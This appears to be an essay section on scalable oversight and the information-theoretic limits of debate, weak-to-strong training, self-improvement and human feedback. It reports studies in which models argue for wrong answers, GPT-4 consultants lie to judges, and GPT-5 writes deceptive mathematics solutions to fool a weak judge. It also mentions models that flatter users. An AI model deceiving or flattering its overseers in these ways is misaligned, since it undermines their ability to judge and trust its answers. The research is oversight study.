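A forecasting study from July 2026 mostly shows the value of computation, though it seems to show the value of information. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) collected 375 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, each with up to 30 documents gathered before the outcome was known. Three copies of gpt-5.4-mini forecast each question. All three saw the half of the documents most relevant to the question, and the researchers divided the other half among them. The copies made forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. A formula combined the results, giving more weight to forecasts closer to 0 or 1.

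The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded as 0 or 1. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Version | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Divided documents, shared reasons | 77.9% | 0.178 |
| Every agent sees all the documents | 75.7% | 0.193 |
| Divided documents, one round with no exchange | 74.1% | 0.206 |
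| Divided documents, agents share forecasts but not reasons | 70.4% | 0.211 |

Every version had the same documents in total, so the inequality set the same ceiling for all of them. Dividing the documents could only reduce what each agent knew. If it helped the group, it did so by changing how the agents used the evidence, for example by making their mistakes less alike. Tran and Kiela's comparisons of one agent with several also kept the total evidence the same.

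The gain from dividing the documents is also small, at 2.2 points of accuracy, or eight questions out of 375. Each default setting that Li and colleagues chose was the best one tested on those same questions, which may slightly overstate how well the method works. The 28-question drop when agents stopped sharing reasons is more convincing.

Li and colleagues explain that drop with the data processing inequality. They argue that when agents exchange only numbers, each forecast depends only on the one before it, so information about the outcome can't increase. But in their setup each agent has its documents in both rounds, and another agent's forecast of 95% is itself evidence about documents the agent receiving it hasn't seen. A forecast can therefore draw on more than the one before it, whether or not agents also exchange reasons. The inequality also can't explain why agents who swapped numbers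 did worse than agents who swapped nothing, since the first group had strictly more information. That group must have used the information badly, perhaps by drifting toward a shared mistake.

### How well does the pattern fit?

One reading of these experiments is that assistants help most when they pass on evidence the judge lacked, and that help with reasoning alone is smaller and less reliable. Kenton and colleagues' study best supports this reading because it tested both kinds of help with the same models and protocols.

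Other comparisons fit less well. Measured against consultancy, debate gained 10 points with human judges in both hidden-passage studies and 22 with Khan and colleagues' model judges. Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairs gained 14 to 16 points with nothing hidden. The scores are not the same, and Elasky and colleagues used a fairer version of consultancy, but these numbers give no sign that help with computation is inherently weaker. QuALITY itself offers another comparison. Anthropic's participants improved by 28 points with the story in front of them and too little time to read it. Khan and colleagues' human judges improved by 28 points with no story at all. (Anthropic's questions had four options instead of two, so the match is partly a coincidence.)

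Whether the judge could check what the assistant supplied seems to matter at least as much as whether she lacked computation or information. Exact quotations, an input that breaks a program and a grid that breaks a rule are all easy to check once someone has found them. Carro and colleagues' judges mostly had to take facts on trust, and their accuracy ended up closest to chance. The studies used different people, models and questions, so this comparison is suggestive at best. A direct test would give the same judges the same questions with and without a way to verify the assistants' claims. Khan and colleagues' comparison of quotations with arguments comes closest to such a test.

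None of these experiments tests the proofs. The hidden-passage judges could not look anything up and saw only what the debaters chose to quote. In both designs, the judges read whole transcripts and formed an overall impression instead of deciding one small step.

Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Stronger honest debaters might therefore raise accuracy, and Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive.

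But dishonest debaters may have been weak too. Michael and colleagues' judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one, because GPT-4 lied so badly that judges could tell. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Khan and colleagues' AI debaters sometimes conceded when they had the wrong side. A judge who does well against models trained to be honest may do worse against one that has learned to deceive, and nobody had trained the debaters in the hidden-passage experiments to win.

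## How can training on a weak or self-made signal produce a better judge?

Suppose a company asks reviewers whether one way of calling a library function is safe. Every call of this kind has the same answer, but each reviewer is right only 60% of the time. If 101 reviewers each label such a call and make their mistakes independently, the majority label is right about 98% of the time.

This is consistent with the data processing inequality. If "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely beforehand, one label carries 0.029 bits about the answer and the majority verdict carries about 0.85. The inequality limits the verdict to the information in all 101 labels combined, which is more than one label carries.

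Training on the labels automatically has the same effect as this vote. A model that can't tell one such call from another has to make the same forecast for all of them. Its average penalty is lowest when the forecast matches the proportions in the labels, so if 60 of the 101 labels are "safe", it learns to give "safe" a probability of about 60%. The answer it rates more likely is then the majority answer. This is also why Rodriguez Dominguez's error floor doesn't apply to a learner whose reviewer makes only random mistakes. A model that memorizes every label separately doesn't benefit, because it memorizes the mistakes too.

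### Errors that lean one way

Now suppose the function looks safe but fails when two parts of a program call it at the same time. Most reviewers miss this, so each label is right only 40% of the time. A majority vote of 101 labels is now wrong about 98% of the time, and collecting more labels makes it wrong even more often.

Someone who knows that reviewers usually get this question wrong can reverse the majority's answer. Without that knowledge, the labels may carry no information. Suppose reviewers are right either 60% or 40% of the time, with equal probability, whatever the true answer. A majority for "safe" is then as common when the function is unsafe as when it is safe, however many labels there are. If the chance that reviewers are right only 40% of the time is instead 10%, the majority of 101 reviewers is right 88% of the time, and more labels cannot raise that above 90%.

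Whether a mistake averages out also depends on what the learner can see. Suppose a labeller is right about 90% of ordinary programs but only 20% of programs that use recursion, in which a function calls itself. If a fifth of all programs use recursion, her labels are right 76% of the time.

- A model that copies each label is right 76% of the time.
- A model that notices recursion and learns the majority label for each kind of program is right about every ordinary program and wrong about every recursive one, so it scores 80%.
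- A model that already understands faults, and takes the labels to mean "has a fault", scores 100%.

Averaging accounts for the rise from 76% to 80%, and the rise from 80% to 100% comes from what the model knew beforehand. But training on the labels favors the 80% model over a perfect one, because the 80% model's answers match 88% of the labels, while correct answers match only 76%.

### A strong model taught by a weak one

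In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small language model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels. If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 75% with the weak labels and 90% with correct ones, the weak labels have recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

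The large models usually outperformed their teachers. On a set of language tasks, GPT-4 with a teacher about as capable as GPT-2 recovered close to 80% of the gap and performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5. This required adding a term to the training objective that encouraged the large model to stay confident in its own answers when they differed from the labels. On the task closest to judging, predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred, ordinary training recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

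The data processing inequality permits these gains because a pretrained model brings side information, W in the earlier notation. The labels mainly have to indicate which of the model's existing concepts the task is about. Choosing one concept from 1,000 equally likely ones takes about 10 bits. Labels that are each right 60% of the time provide 0.029 bits apiece, so the choice requires at least 340 or so of them. Teaching the concept to a model that lacked it could take far more labels.

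Burns and colleagues found that larger students recovered more of the performance gap from the same weak labels on the language tasks, which suggests that pretraining mattered more than averaging there. They also warned that the experiment may overstate how well the method works. The pretraining text came from people who could do these tasks, so it probably contained many correct answers, but it would contain fewer for a task that no person has mastered. A future model might also easily predict human mistakes and learn to reproduce them.

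A student can outperform its teacher even without pretraining. In 2025, Marko Medvedev and colleagues proved this for simple networks in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*. A large network trained only on a small one's labels can outperform it if training stops early. The student learns the broad pattern in the labels before it learns the teacher's particular errors. They also proved limits on how much the student can gain.

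Another line of theory relies on a condition called expansion, which *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes as recently adapted to explain how strong students can surpass weak teachers. Roughly, any small group of wrongly labelled cases must have many correctly labelled neighbors, so that a student who treats similar cases alike corrects the mistakes. The labeller who misjudges recursive programs breaks this condition if the student sees those programs as similar mainly to one another, because their nearest neighbors then have wrong labels too.

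### Learning from its own best answers

A model can also train on a signal it makes itself. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) argues that the gain from this training is computational, in response to the objection that it cannot create information the model lacks. The paper calls the mechanism sharpening.

Language models are often better at recognizing a good answer than at producing one. This can happen because they write one piece of text at a time. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to starting its answer with A and 40% to starting with B. After A, it divides its probability equally among ten continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. If the model always picks the likeliest next piece, it starts with A and produces an answer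 with a probability of 6%, even though it gives one answer starting with B six times that probability.

Sampling can find that answer. Among ten complete answers drawn at random, the 36% answer appears at least once about 99% of the time, and the model can pick it out by comparing the probabilities. Sharpening then trains the model on many answers selected this way. Once the model gives the best answer more than a 50% chance, it can produce that answer piece by piece without a search, because the searching was done during training. A judge sharpened this way would immediately give the verdict it previously reached by drafting fifty opinions and choosing one.

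Huang and colleagues proved that methods of this kind need a number of samples that grows with a quantity called coverage, the average over questions of

1 / (the probability that the model gives to its best answer)

If each sample has a 2% chance of being the best answer, 150 samples will include it about 95% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, reaching 95% takes about three million samples. Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can provably avoid needing so many samples for some kinds of models, but not in general.

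Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question and trained on the most likely one. For the small model Phi3.5-Mini, accuracy rose by 19% of its starting value on the MATH problem set, 12% on a set of logic questions, and 2% on the easier GSM8K problems. These figures come from the best point in each training run, so they somewhat overstate the gains. Huang and colleagues also report that the models almost always produced at least one right answer in 50 tries. That means little on the yes/no and multiple-choice tasks, where random guessing would do the same.

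This mechanism does not ensure that the likeliest answer is true. Choosing among more samples sometimes lowered accuracy when the model was weak at the task or when the likeliest answers were short and left out the reasoning.

The earlier vote shows why. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly in 60% of its attempts, the majority of 101 attempts is almost always right. If it answers correctly in only 40%, the majority is almost always wrong. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on 70% of questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Single attempts are then right 54% of the time, and majorities 69%. If the questions were split evenly between the two kinds, both figures would be 50%. Taking the majority of repeated attempts removes the randomness in a model's answers but not its systematic errors.

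### Making the answers fit together

Sharpening deals with one question at a time. Qiu and colleagues study methods that make a model's answers to many questions support one another. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set:

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

In one example, a model predicts which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on fries. For burgers alone, mustard (35%) beats mayonnaise (30%), and for fries alone, ketchup (35%) beats mayonnaise (30%). But mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has a probability of 17.5%, while mayonnaise on both has 30%, so answering the questions together gives a different result from answering them separately.

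Listing every combination of answers quickly becomes impossible. The alternative is to start with any set of answers, choose one question, answer it again in light of the current answers to the others, and repeat. Qiu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this eventually samples sets of answers in proportion to their probability, or concentrates on the most coherent sets if the sampling favors likely answers strongly enough. They also treat debate as this procedure with two questions, one for each side. Their version has no judge, so the result does not cover debates in which a person checks a disputed step.

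The gain in accuracy comes from pretraining. Qiu and colleagues' main theorem gives a worst-case minimum accuracy for a learner that has a few correct labels and many unlabelled questions, and that balances agreement with the labels against coherence. That minimum is highest when the probabilities used to measure coherence are as close as possible to those of the process that generates the true answers. A pretrained model is usually the best available approximation of that process. Qiu and colleagues caution that this does not show coherence to be better than other ways of preventing overfitting, which they did not test.

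The method fails when the pretrained model is a poor guide to the subject. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large if the questions are unrelated to anything in the training data. Too many unlabelled questions on a narrow topic can also overwhelm what little the model learned about it.

A systematic error in the training text is harder to notice. If the manual, the tutorials and the forum posts all repeat the false claim that the library function is safe, answers that repeat it will fit together very well. Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining knowledge makes most coherent falsehoods improbable, but they leave open whether it always singles out the truth. They also write that an adversary who makes its answers plausible across many related questions must in effect be truthful, but this holds only if the model used to measure plausibility favors true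 answers on those questions.

One of their experiments tests judging directly. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and, when told to, incorrect but convincing ones. A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, was the judge. When it scored each solution alone, by how probable it found the text, it gave higher scores to the deceptive ones. When it instead scored solutions to about five related problems by how much more probable they were together than separately, the honest ones scored higher. So the same weak judge did better when it compared answers across questions, without any new labels. It isn't clear that this would work against a model that had learned to deceive by itself, since GPT-5 was following an instruction.

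### Why a closed loop adds no information

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on all such methods in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. Let Pₜ be the model's parameters after round t, Qₜ the questions and answers it generates, and X the capability it is trying to acquire, treated as an unknown. Each round of training produces the next parameters from Pₜ and Qₜ. The assumption is that neither the generation nor the training uses any signal about X except Pₜ. Then X → Pₜ → (Pₜ, Qₜ) → Pₜ₊₁ is a Markov chain, and

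I(Pₜ₊₁;X) ≤ I(Pₜ,Qₜ;X) = I(Pₜ;X)

The equality holds because the model made Qₜ from its own parameters and random noise. By induction, no later version contains more information about X than the first one. Wang and colleagues call this generative containment.

Sharpening is compatible with this result. Anyone with the original parameters and unlimited computing power could run the training and obtain the sharpened model, so the original already contained all the information in the sharpened one. Training makes answers easier to compute, so usable information rises while mutual information stays the same or falls.

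In Wang and colleagues' own method, one model writes questions, another answers each question eight times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Training this way, without an answer key, raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6% to 53.6%. The eight answers contained no information that the model's parameters lacked, but training on the most common answer made the model more likely to give that answer on its first attempt.

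The theorem also hardly restricts what a closed loop can learn about questions whose answers follow from definitions, such as whether 2,047 is prime. Shannon's measure assigns no uncertainty to those answers, so the loop could in principle discover any amount of mathematics without breaking the limit. Wang and colleagues count checking against correct answers as an outside signal. In mathematics, an answer key saves computation rather than supplying missing information, although a model may still need it to learn. The limit applies in full to facts that could have been otherwise, such as which customers gave consent.

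### Where does the improvement stop?

Generative containment sets a ceiling on improvement but does not predict how close a model will get to it, or how soon. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) try to describe how improvement unfolds in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. They compare a model's ordinary answers with the best answers it selects from several attempts. The gap between the two drives the improvement and shrinks as the ordinary answers get better.

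Sun and colleagues measure the ordinary answers (the solver) and the selected ones (the verifier) by uncertainty, so lower is better. Suppose the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.6, the solver improves three times as fast, and progress ends when the gap falls to 0.1. The gap then closes by 0.3, with the solver falling by 0.45 to 0.55 and the verifier by 0.15 to 0.45. In the model, both approach these limits exponentially, so most of the gain comes early. Sun and colleagues found curves of this shape in several language models.

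The model describes the shape better than it explains the limit. It implies that a solver that starts out worse can finish better. If the solver had started at 1.2, with everything else the same, it would have ended at 0.45. Uncertainty is also a doubtful measure of capability, because it measures how much probability the solver assigns to its own answers, so a confidently wrong solver would score very well.

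Studies that measured accuracy directly found that the gains stop and sometimes reverse. Qiu and colleagues ran their coherence procedure for 40 rounds with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on sets of 100 GSM8K problems. In the best setting, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Individual runs peaked at an average of 45.9%, typically around round 20, and then declined, but stopping each run at its peak would require knowing the right answers.

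Wang and colleagues saw a longer decline in a 15-round experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH. At five points they had the model solve 500 new problems eight times each.

| Round | Right on one try | Right at least once in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
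| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The containment theorem cannot explain this decline. It allows a model to lose information but does not require it, and this run was not a closed loop, because answers were graded against the correct ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to training on answers the model could already produce, which concentrates it on a shrinking set of solutions. They detect the problem by training a small separate model on one round's text and measuring how much worse it predicts the next round's text. A difference near zero means the next round contains little new. In this run, that happened at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across six self-training methods, using this signal to decide when to stop raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%.

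Even perfect checking does not guarantee that a model learns to solve new kinds of problems. Strozzi (2026) tested this in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, using a small programming language for transforming text. Each task gives a few inputs and outputs, and a 4-billion-parameter model has to write a program that turns the inputs into the outputs. An interpreter can check any answer exactly. The model trained on its own programs that passed, and after each of two rounds it solved more tasks within eight attempts.

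When Strozzi then gave the models 64 attempts, the original model now solved more tasks than the trained one in all four repetitions of the experiment. This can happen, for example, if the original model has a 3% chance of solving each of a group of tasks on any attempt. It solves 22% of them within eight attempts and 86% within 64. Training raises the chance to 30% for half of the tasks and lowers it to 0.5% for the rest. The trained model solves 49% within eight attempts but only 64% within 64.

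Strozzi suggests that the exact checker may be part of the cause, because it can only reward correct programs that the model has already written. If one attempt in a thousand passes, each result carries only about 0.011 bits of information. Four repetitions with one small model are limited evidence, and Strozzi cites a contrary result from ProRL, where much longer reinforcement learning on varied tasks produced models that solved problems the original model had failed to solve at any number of attempts tested. Strozzi's method ran for only a few rounds and did not encourage the model to explore.

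In the same experiment, Strozzi trained a critic to judge programs, with better results. The critic had to choose among programs that fit the two examples the model could see but often disagreed on other inputs. It was trained on candidates that the interpreter had marked as right or wrong. On tasks where the candidates disagreed, it chose a correct program 92.5% of the time, compared with 53.3% for a simple method without a critic. The two visible examples did not settle which program was right, so the critic must have learned from its training labels which kinds of program were likely to be correct. But those labels were exact, and most evaluators of AI work have no interpreter to supply them.

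Outside material can also extend a loop that has run out of new content. Wang and colleagues added mathematics questions from public collections, without their answers, and raised the average score from 53.6% to 55.7%. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a method that draws on documents instead. One model writes tasks based on a document and a hidden list of criteria for marking them, and another model attempts the tasks. If G is the list of criteria, d the document and q the task, the method requires

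I(G;d|q) > 0

The document must therefore give the marker information about a good answer that the task does not contain. The marks then carry information from the document into training, so the loop is not closed. The marks show how well answers meet the criteria, so if the model that wrote the criteria misread the document, the solver learns the misreading.

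## What must come from the human however long the chain is?

Suppose two users send an assistant the same request to explain photosynthesis, but one wants two sentences and the other wants two pages. No amount of reasoning about the request will reveal which length a user wants, because that is a fact about the person. Checking a program for faults is different, because the program's text can settle whether it has one.

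The same goes for facts about groups, such as how much extra travel time a town's residents would accept for fewer road deaths. The objection to recursive evaluation is strongest for targets like these, because evidence about what people want has to come from people originally.

### Four bits about ten preferences

Suppose a user's preferences come down to ten two-way choices, such as short or long answers. If all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible profiles are equally likely, the chain starts with 10 bits of uncertainty about hers. If her feedback conveys 4 bits about her profile and the chain has no other evidence about her, then by the data processing inequality its verdict carries at most 4 bits about her profile, leaving at least 6 bits of uncertainty.

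Fano's inequality, which an earlier section used for yes/no questions, turns this into a limit on accuracy. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the idea as follows. To remove the remaining uncertainty, one could first ask whether the verdict is right. The answer is worth at most 1 bit. If the verdict is wrong, which happens with probability Pₑ, the true profile is one of the other 1,023, and finding out which is worth less than 10 bits. So 6 is at most 1 + 10Pₑ, and Pₑ is at least 50%. For M equally likely profiles, the general form is

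Pₑ ≥ 1 − (I(Y;V) + 1) / log₂ M

Any chain, however long and however capable its evaluators, therefore picks the wrong profile at least half the time.

Even 50% accuracy is usually out of reach. If the 4 bits are the user's answers to four of the ten questions, the chain has to guess the other six, and it gets them all right 1.6% of the time (1 in 64). No other feedback with 16 possible messages does better, because the chain has one best guess per message and so can name at most 16 of the 1,024 profiles. Fano's inequality allows higher accuracy because it covers every way of conveying 4 bits on average, including feedback that reveals the whole profile 40% of the time and is otherwise blank.

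But a chain can be useful without getting the whole profile right. With four answers and six guesses, it gets seven of the ten preferences right on average. Scarlett and Cevher also give a version of the inequality for approximate answers. If up to two wrong preferences are acceptable, each guessed profile succeeds for 56 possible profiles, and with 4 bits the inequality no longer sets a minimum error.

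### Can more labels get past the limit?

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies this reasoning to training on human feedback. Cao models the person giving feedback as a channel with two stages, in which their values shape their judgment of a particular case and that judgment shapes their feedback. Each stage can pass on only so much information. Cao calls the first limit cognitive capacity and the second articulation capacity. In each context, feedback can carry no more information about the person's values than the smaller of the two capacities. Let C be the average of this smaller capacity over contexts, in bits.

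The theorem needs M equally likely value profiles that call for different actions. The best action for a profile has a loss of at most ε, and acting on the wrong profile has a loss of at least ε + Δ, where all losses are between 0 and 1. Then, whatever method the learner uses,

average loss ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

If a wrong profile has a loss of 1 and the right one has a loss of 0, then C = 4 and M = 1,024 give the 50% floor from the example above. The floor can be much lower when some mistakes are minor. Cao's examples include rankings, where the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order. Six items have 720 possible orders, but two orders may differ in only one of 15 pairs, so with C = 4 the floor is only about 3%.

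Adding labels can lower the minimum error when several labels concern the same target. Cao concludes that it cannot, because the number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, but the theorem covers a learner who sees one piece of feedback about one person's values and then acts. If the learner sees several, the bound depends on the information they carry together. Scarlett and Cevher show that this can be as much as the sum of what each carries, provided the signals are independent once the target is fixed. For 1,024 profiles and 4 bits per message, Fano's inequality gives a minimum error of 50% after one message and 10% after two, and it no longer rules out zero error after three. Three messages can be enough, since a user who answers four yes-or-no questions per message can cover the ten needed to identify a profile.

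The claim does hold when each label concerns a different person whose preferences are unrelated to anyone else's, so even a million labels would give no information about the next user. Cao's second main result, an upper limit on error, uses a dataset of this kind. Each label has its own target, and the total information grows in proportion to the number of labels.

Real people resemble one another, so most cases fall in between. Suppose everyone agrees on six of the ten preferences and only four vary. Labels from other users can settle the six, and a new user's 4 bits are enough to settle the other four if her feedback is about them.

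Thousands of people can give evidence about a single target, the town's trade-off. A random sample of 1,000 residents usually estimates the share who would accept longer journeys to within about three percentage points. But someone still has to decide whether 55% support counts as the town accepting the trade-off.

Cao also suggests that once labels have conveyed all they can about a person's values, further training fits quirks of the feedback, which may help explain why models flatter users. A consistent quirk in the labels would be enough for that explanation, even without a fixed floor. Cao leaves measuring the capacities to future work, so the theory can't yet be used to calculate how high the floor is for any actual feedback system.

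### How much does one comparison reveal?

In the most common form of human feedback, a person picks the better of two answers. Each choice carries at most 1 bit. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, estimated how much a choice carries in practice, using an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The right answer was known for each pair. One choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was.

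Xing proves a version of Fano's inequality for many labels about one target, in which the minimum error depends on the total information in the labels. By that inequality, a chain needs at least 8 bits to identify one of 1,024 profiles 90% of the time. If each preference judgment carried 0.33 bits, that would take at least 25 comparisons. This is only a rough guide, because judging angles may be easier or harder than judging answers.

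Xing's main concern is that people have limited attention. Suppose the log-odds of choosing one answer over another are

default + attention × difference in value

The difference in value is the one the person would see after considering everything relevant. The default covers influences such as answer order or formatting. A 50–50 split can mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better for a reason few people noticed. The minimum number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so halving attention quadruples it.

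Uneven attention can also mislead the usual training method even when most people choose correctly. In an example based on Xing's, answer A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. About 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, because C's faults are obvious next to B but not next to A. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score and treats a larger majority as a larger difference in score, so it ranks B above A. Counting only majorities would give the right order, so the labels did contain the information needed to rank the answers correctly.

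Better methods don't help if the defaults are also unknown. If 60% of people choose A over B, A may be slightly better, or B may be much better while A's tidier layout attracts people who don't notice. Collecting more votes only makes the 60% estimate more precise. Xing proves that any set of values can fit the observed choices exactly, given suitable defaults. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) studies a related problem, in which feedback is misleading in a certain fraction of cases and the learner can ask only a limited number of questions.

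To separate these explanations, a learner needs another kind of evidence or some reason to rule out certain defaults. Response time could provide such evidence. In the experiment with tilted bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, roughly 350 times as much as the choice did. Richer answers could also help. A rating on a ten-point scale can carry up to 3.3 bits, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that feedback about the strength of preferences produced models that people preferred. The capacity of human feedback is therefore limited, but the limit depends partly on what people are asked.

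Xing also looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Giving each model a single score could not fully explain the votes. The mismatch was larger than chance would produce, but it was only 0.0034 bits per comparison. Pooling voters with different tastes could cause the same pattern, so the result doesn't confirm that uneven attention is responsible.

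### Learning a judge's criterion from her verdicts

Debate has the same difficulty when the judge's own standards define the right answer, because the debaters then have to find out what those standards are. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Tosca Lechner and colleagues study debaters who know only that their judge is on a list of possible judges. In each round, the debaters receive a yes/no question, one proposes an answer, both argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The correct answer is the one that a debater could persuade this judge to accept whatever the opponent said. The debaters never see the correct answer, only the judge's verdict on the arguments they actually made.

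Lechner and colleagues first consider debaters who cooperate to learn the criterion and make no random choices. They prove that the lowest limit on mistakes that these debaters can guarantee equals the debate learning dimension, d, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force. The adversary chooses every question and may give any verdicts that fit at least one judge on the list. At the end, the adversary reveals whichever remaining judge makes the most of the debaters' answers wrong. Earlier answers stay in doubt until then because the debaters never learn which ones were wrong.

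This number depends on the list of possible judges and the length of the debates, not on the debaters' computing power. A more capable debater could reduce it only by starting with a shorter list, which requires evidence about the judge.

Wrong verdicts cause more mistakes here than in ordinary learning. When a learner is told the supposed right answer after each guess, and k of those answers are false, the best methods make roughly k mistakes if k is large. Lechner and colleagues construct lists of judges for which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. They also give a method that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average for any list with a finite d. With d = 10 and k = 20, that limit is 3,200 mistakes, which is a weak guarantee unless there are many more questions than that.

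One example shows the difference. A judge's right answer is either "yes" to every question or "no" to every question. But on each question, one of the four possible pairs of arguments leads her to the opposite verdict, and the debaters don't know which pair. If she makes no other mistakes, the debaters have a strategy that averages fewer than nine wrong answers in total, however many questions there are. If an adversary can also corrupt an average of k verdicts, it can make the debaters average at least 1.5k wrong answers, whatever strategy they use.

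Competition can make learning harder too. Lechner and colleagues describe a case in which competing debaters who follow good strategies for winning may be wrong on half of all questions, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. But cooperation undermines the guarantees in the earlier section on checking, which depend on a debater who wants to expose the other's errors.

Lechner and colleagues also question the assumption, common in the theory of debate, that an AI's advantage over people is mainly computing power. According to a widely held conjecture, the extended Church–Turing thesis, an ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical machine. If this is right, even very advanced AI is unlikely to solve the hardest problems in PSPACE. They argue that when a system appears to do so, as AlphaFold does when it predicts protein structures, it has probably learned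 something about the cases that occur in nature. An AI's advantage over people may therefore be mainly learned facts.

The argument works against the idealized debaters in the proofs but not against ordinary differences in speed. A simulation can take thousands of times longer and still count as "efficient", but the programmer with one day to review 20,000 lines has no time to run it. If learned facts matter more than speed, though, a judge mainly needs some way to tell which of the claimed facts are true.

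### Pretraining may leave only a choice

One reply to the objection is that a model learns much about people from text before any evaluator gives feedback. The examples above assumed that all 1,024 profiles were equally likely. Suppose instead that the model has learned that 95% of users have one of eight equally common profiles, and that the other 5% are spread evenly over the remaining 1,016. The uncertainty is then 3.6 bits instead of 10. Three well-chosen yes/no answers can distinguish the eight common profiles, so a chain with those answers is right about 95% of the time.

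In communication theory, this is the familiar result that a sender needs to convey only what the receiver doesn't already know. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) applies it to two agents with different amounts of memory. Under certain conditions, the number of bits they need per step falls to the sender's uncertainty given what the receiver can already distinguish. The parallel with human feedback is loose, because Nixon treats the AI as the sender and the person as the receiver.

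Some evidence suggests that pretrained models need relatively little additional information. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how short a program can be and still adapt a pretrained model to perform well at a task. Programs of a few kilobytes, or tens of thousands of bits, were enough for mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. That is very little compared with the size of the model. After further training on the desired behavior, less than a kilobyte was enough, though this figure excludes any information the further training supplied. None of the tasks involved learning what a particular person wants.

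Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) similarly suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them as the assistant. If so, feedback mostly has to indicate which character people want, just as the weak labels in the previous section mostly had to indicate which concept the task was about.

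Under this reply, the chain still relies on human evidence, because the text came from people, but most of that evidence no longer has to pass through the evaluator at the base. Evidence about people in general is also little help in identifying what sets one person apart. In the example with eight common profiles, the chain's errors fall almost entirely on the 5% of users with unusual preferences. If the three answers from one of these users suggest a common profile, the chain can't detect that it has misread her, however long it is, unless someone asks her more questions.

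### What a person would want after reflection

Asking more questions helps only if the answers express what the person really wants. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes the common assumption that preferences adequately represent human values, and notes that current training methods treat preferences as unchanging and the same for everyone. A better target may be what people would prefer after thinking carefully. Xing's "deliberative reward" is close to this. Lechner and colleagues attribute a similar assumption to research on scalable oversight, that our true preferences are a function we find hard to compute.

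Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight, which lands at 3 a.m. She has a meeting at 8 a.m. and knows that she works badly without sleep. Once she connects these facts, she prefers a later flight that costs $40 more. She needed no new evidence about the world, so she had a computation gap. An assistant that points out the arrival time can help close it.

If she has mentioned the meeting and her need for sleep, the assistant can work out her likely preference. If she has mentioned neither, it lacks information that she has, but it can still raise the arrival time and let her do the rest of the reasoning. Her first answers might match her considered preferences 60% of the time, and her answers after a reminder 90% of the time. If the two possible preferences are equally likely beforehand, the reminder raises the information in each answer from 0.03 bits to 0.53. The data processing inequality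 allows this because her first answer never contained everything she knew about herself. Xing similarly argues that oversight in general helps to the extent that it increases people's attention on the comparisons that matter.

This reply shifts work from the human to the chain only if reflection leads to a definite answer. Suppose she would choose the later flight if she considered sleep first and the cheap one if she considered money first. Her existing beliefs and desires then don't determine a single considered preference, and an assistant that chooses the order of the arguments also chooses part of the answer. The assistant could try several orders and see whether her conclusions agree. If they don't, more computation won't settle which one she should act on. She has to decide which way of reflecting she trusts, and the chain can get that information only from her.

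## What if the deciding fact is one nobody in the chain can check?

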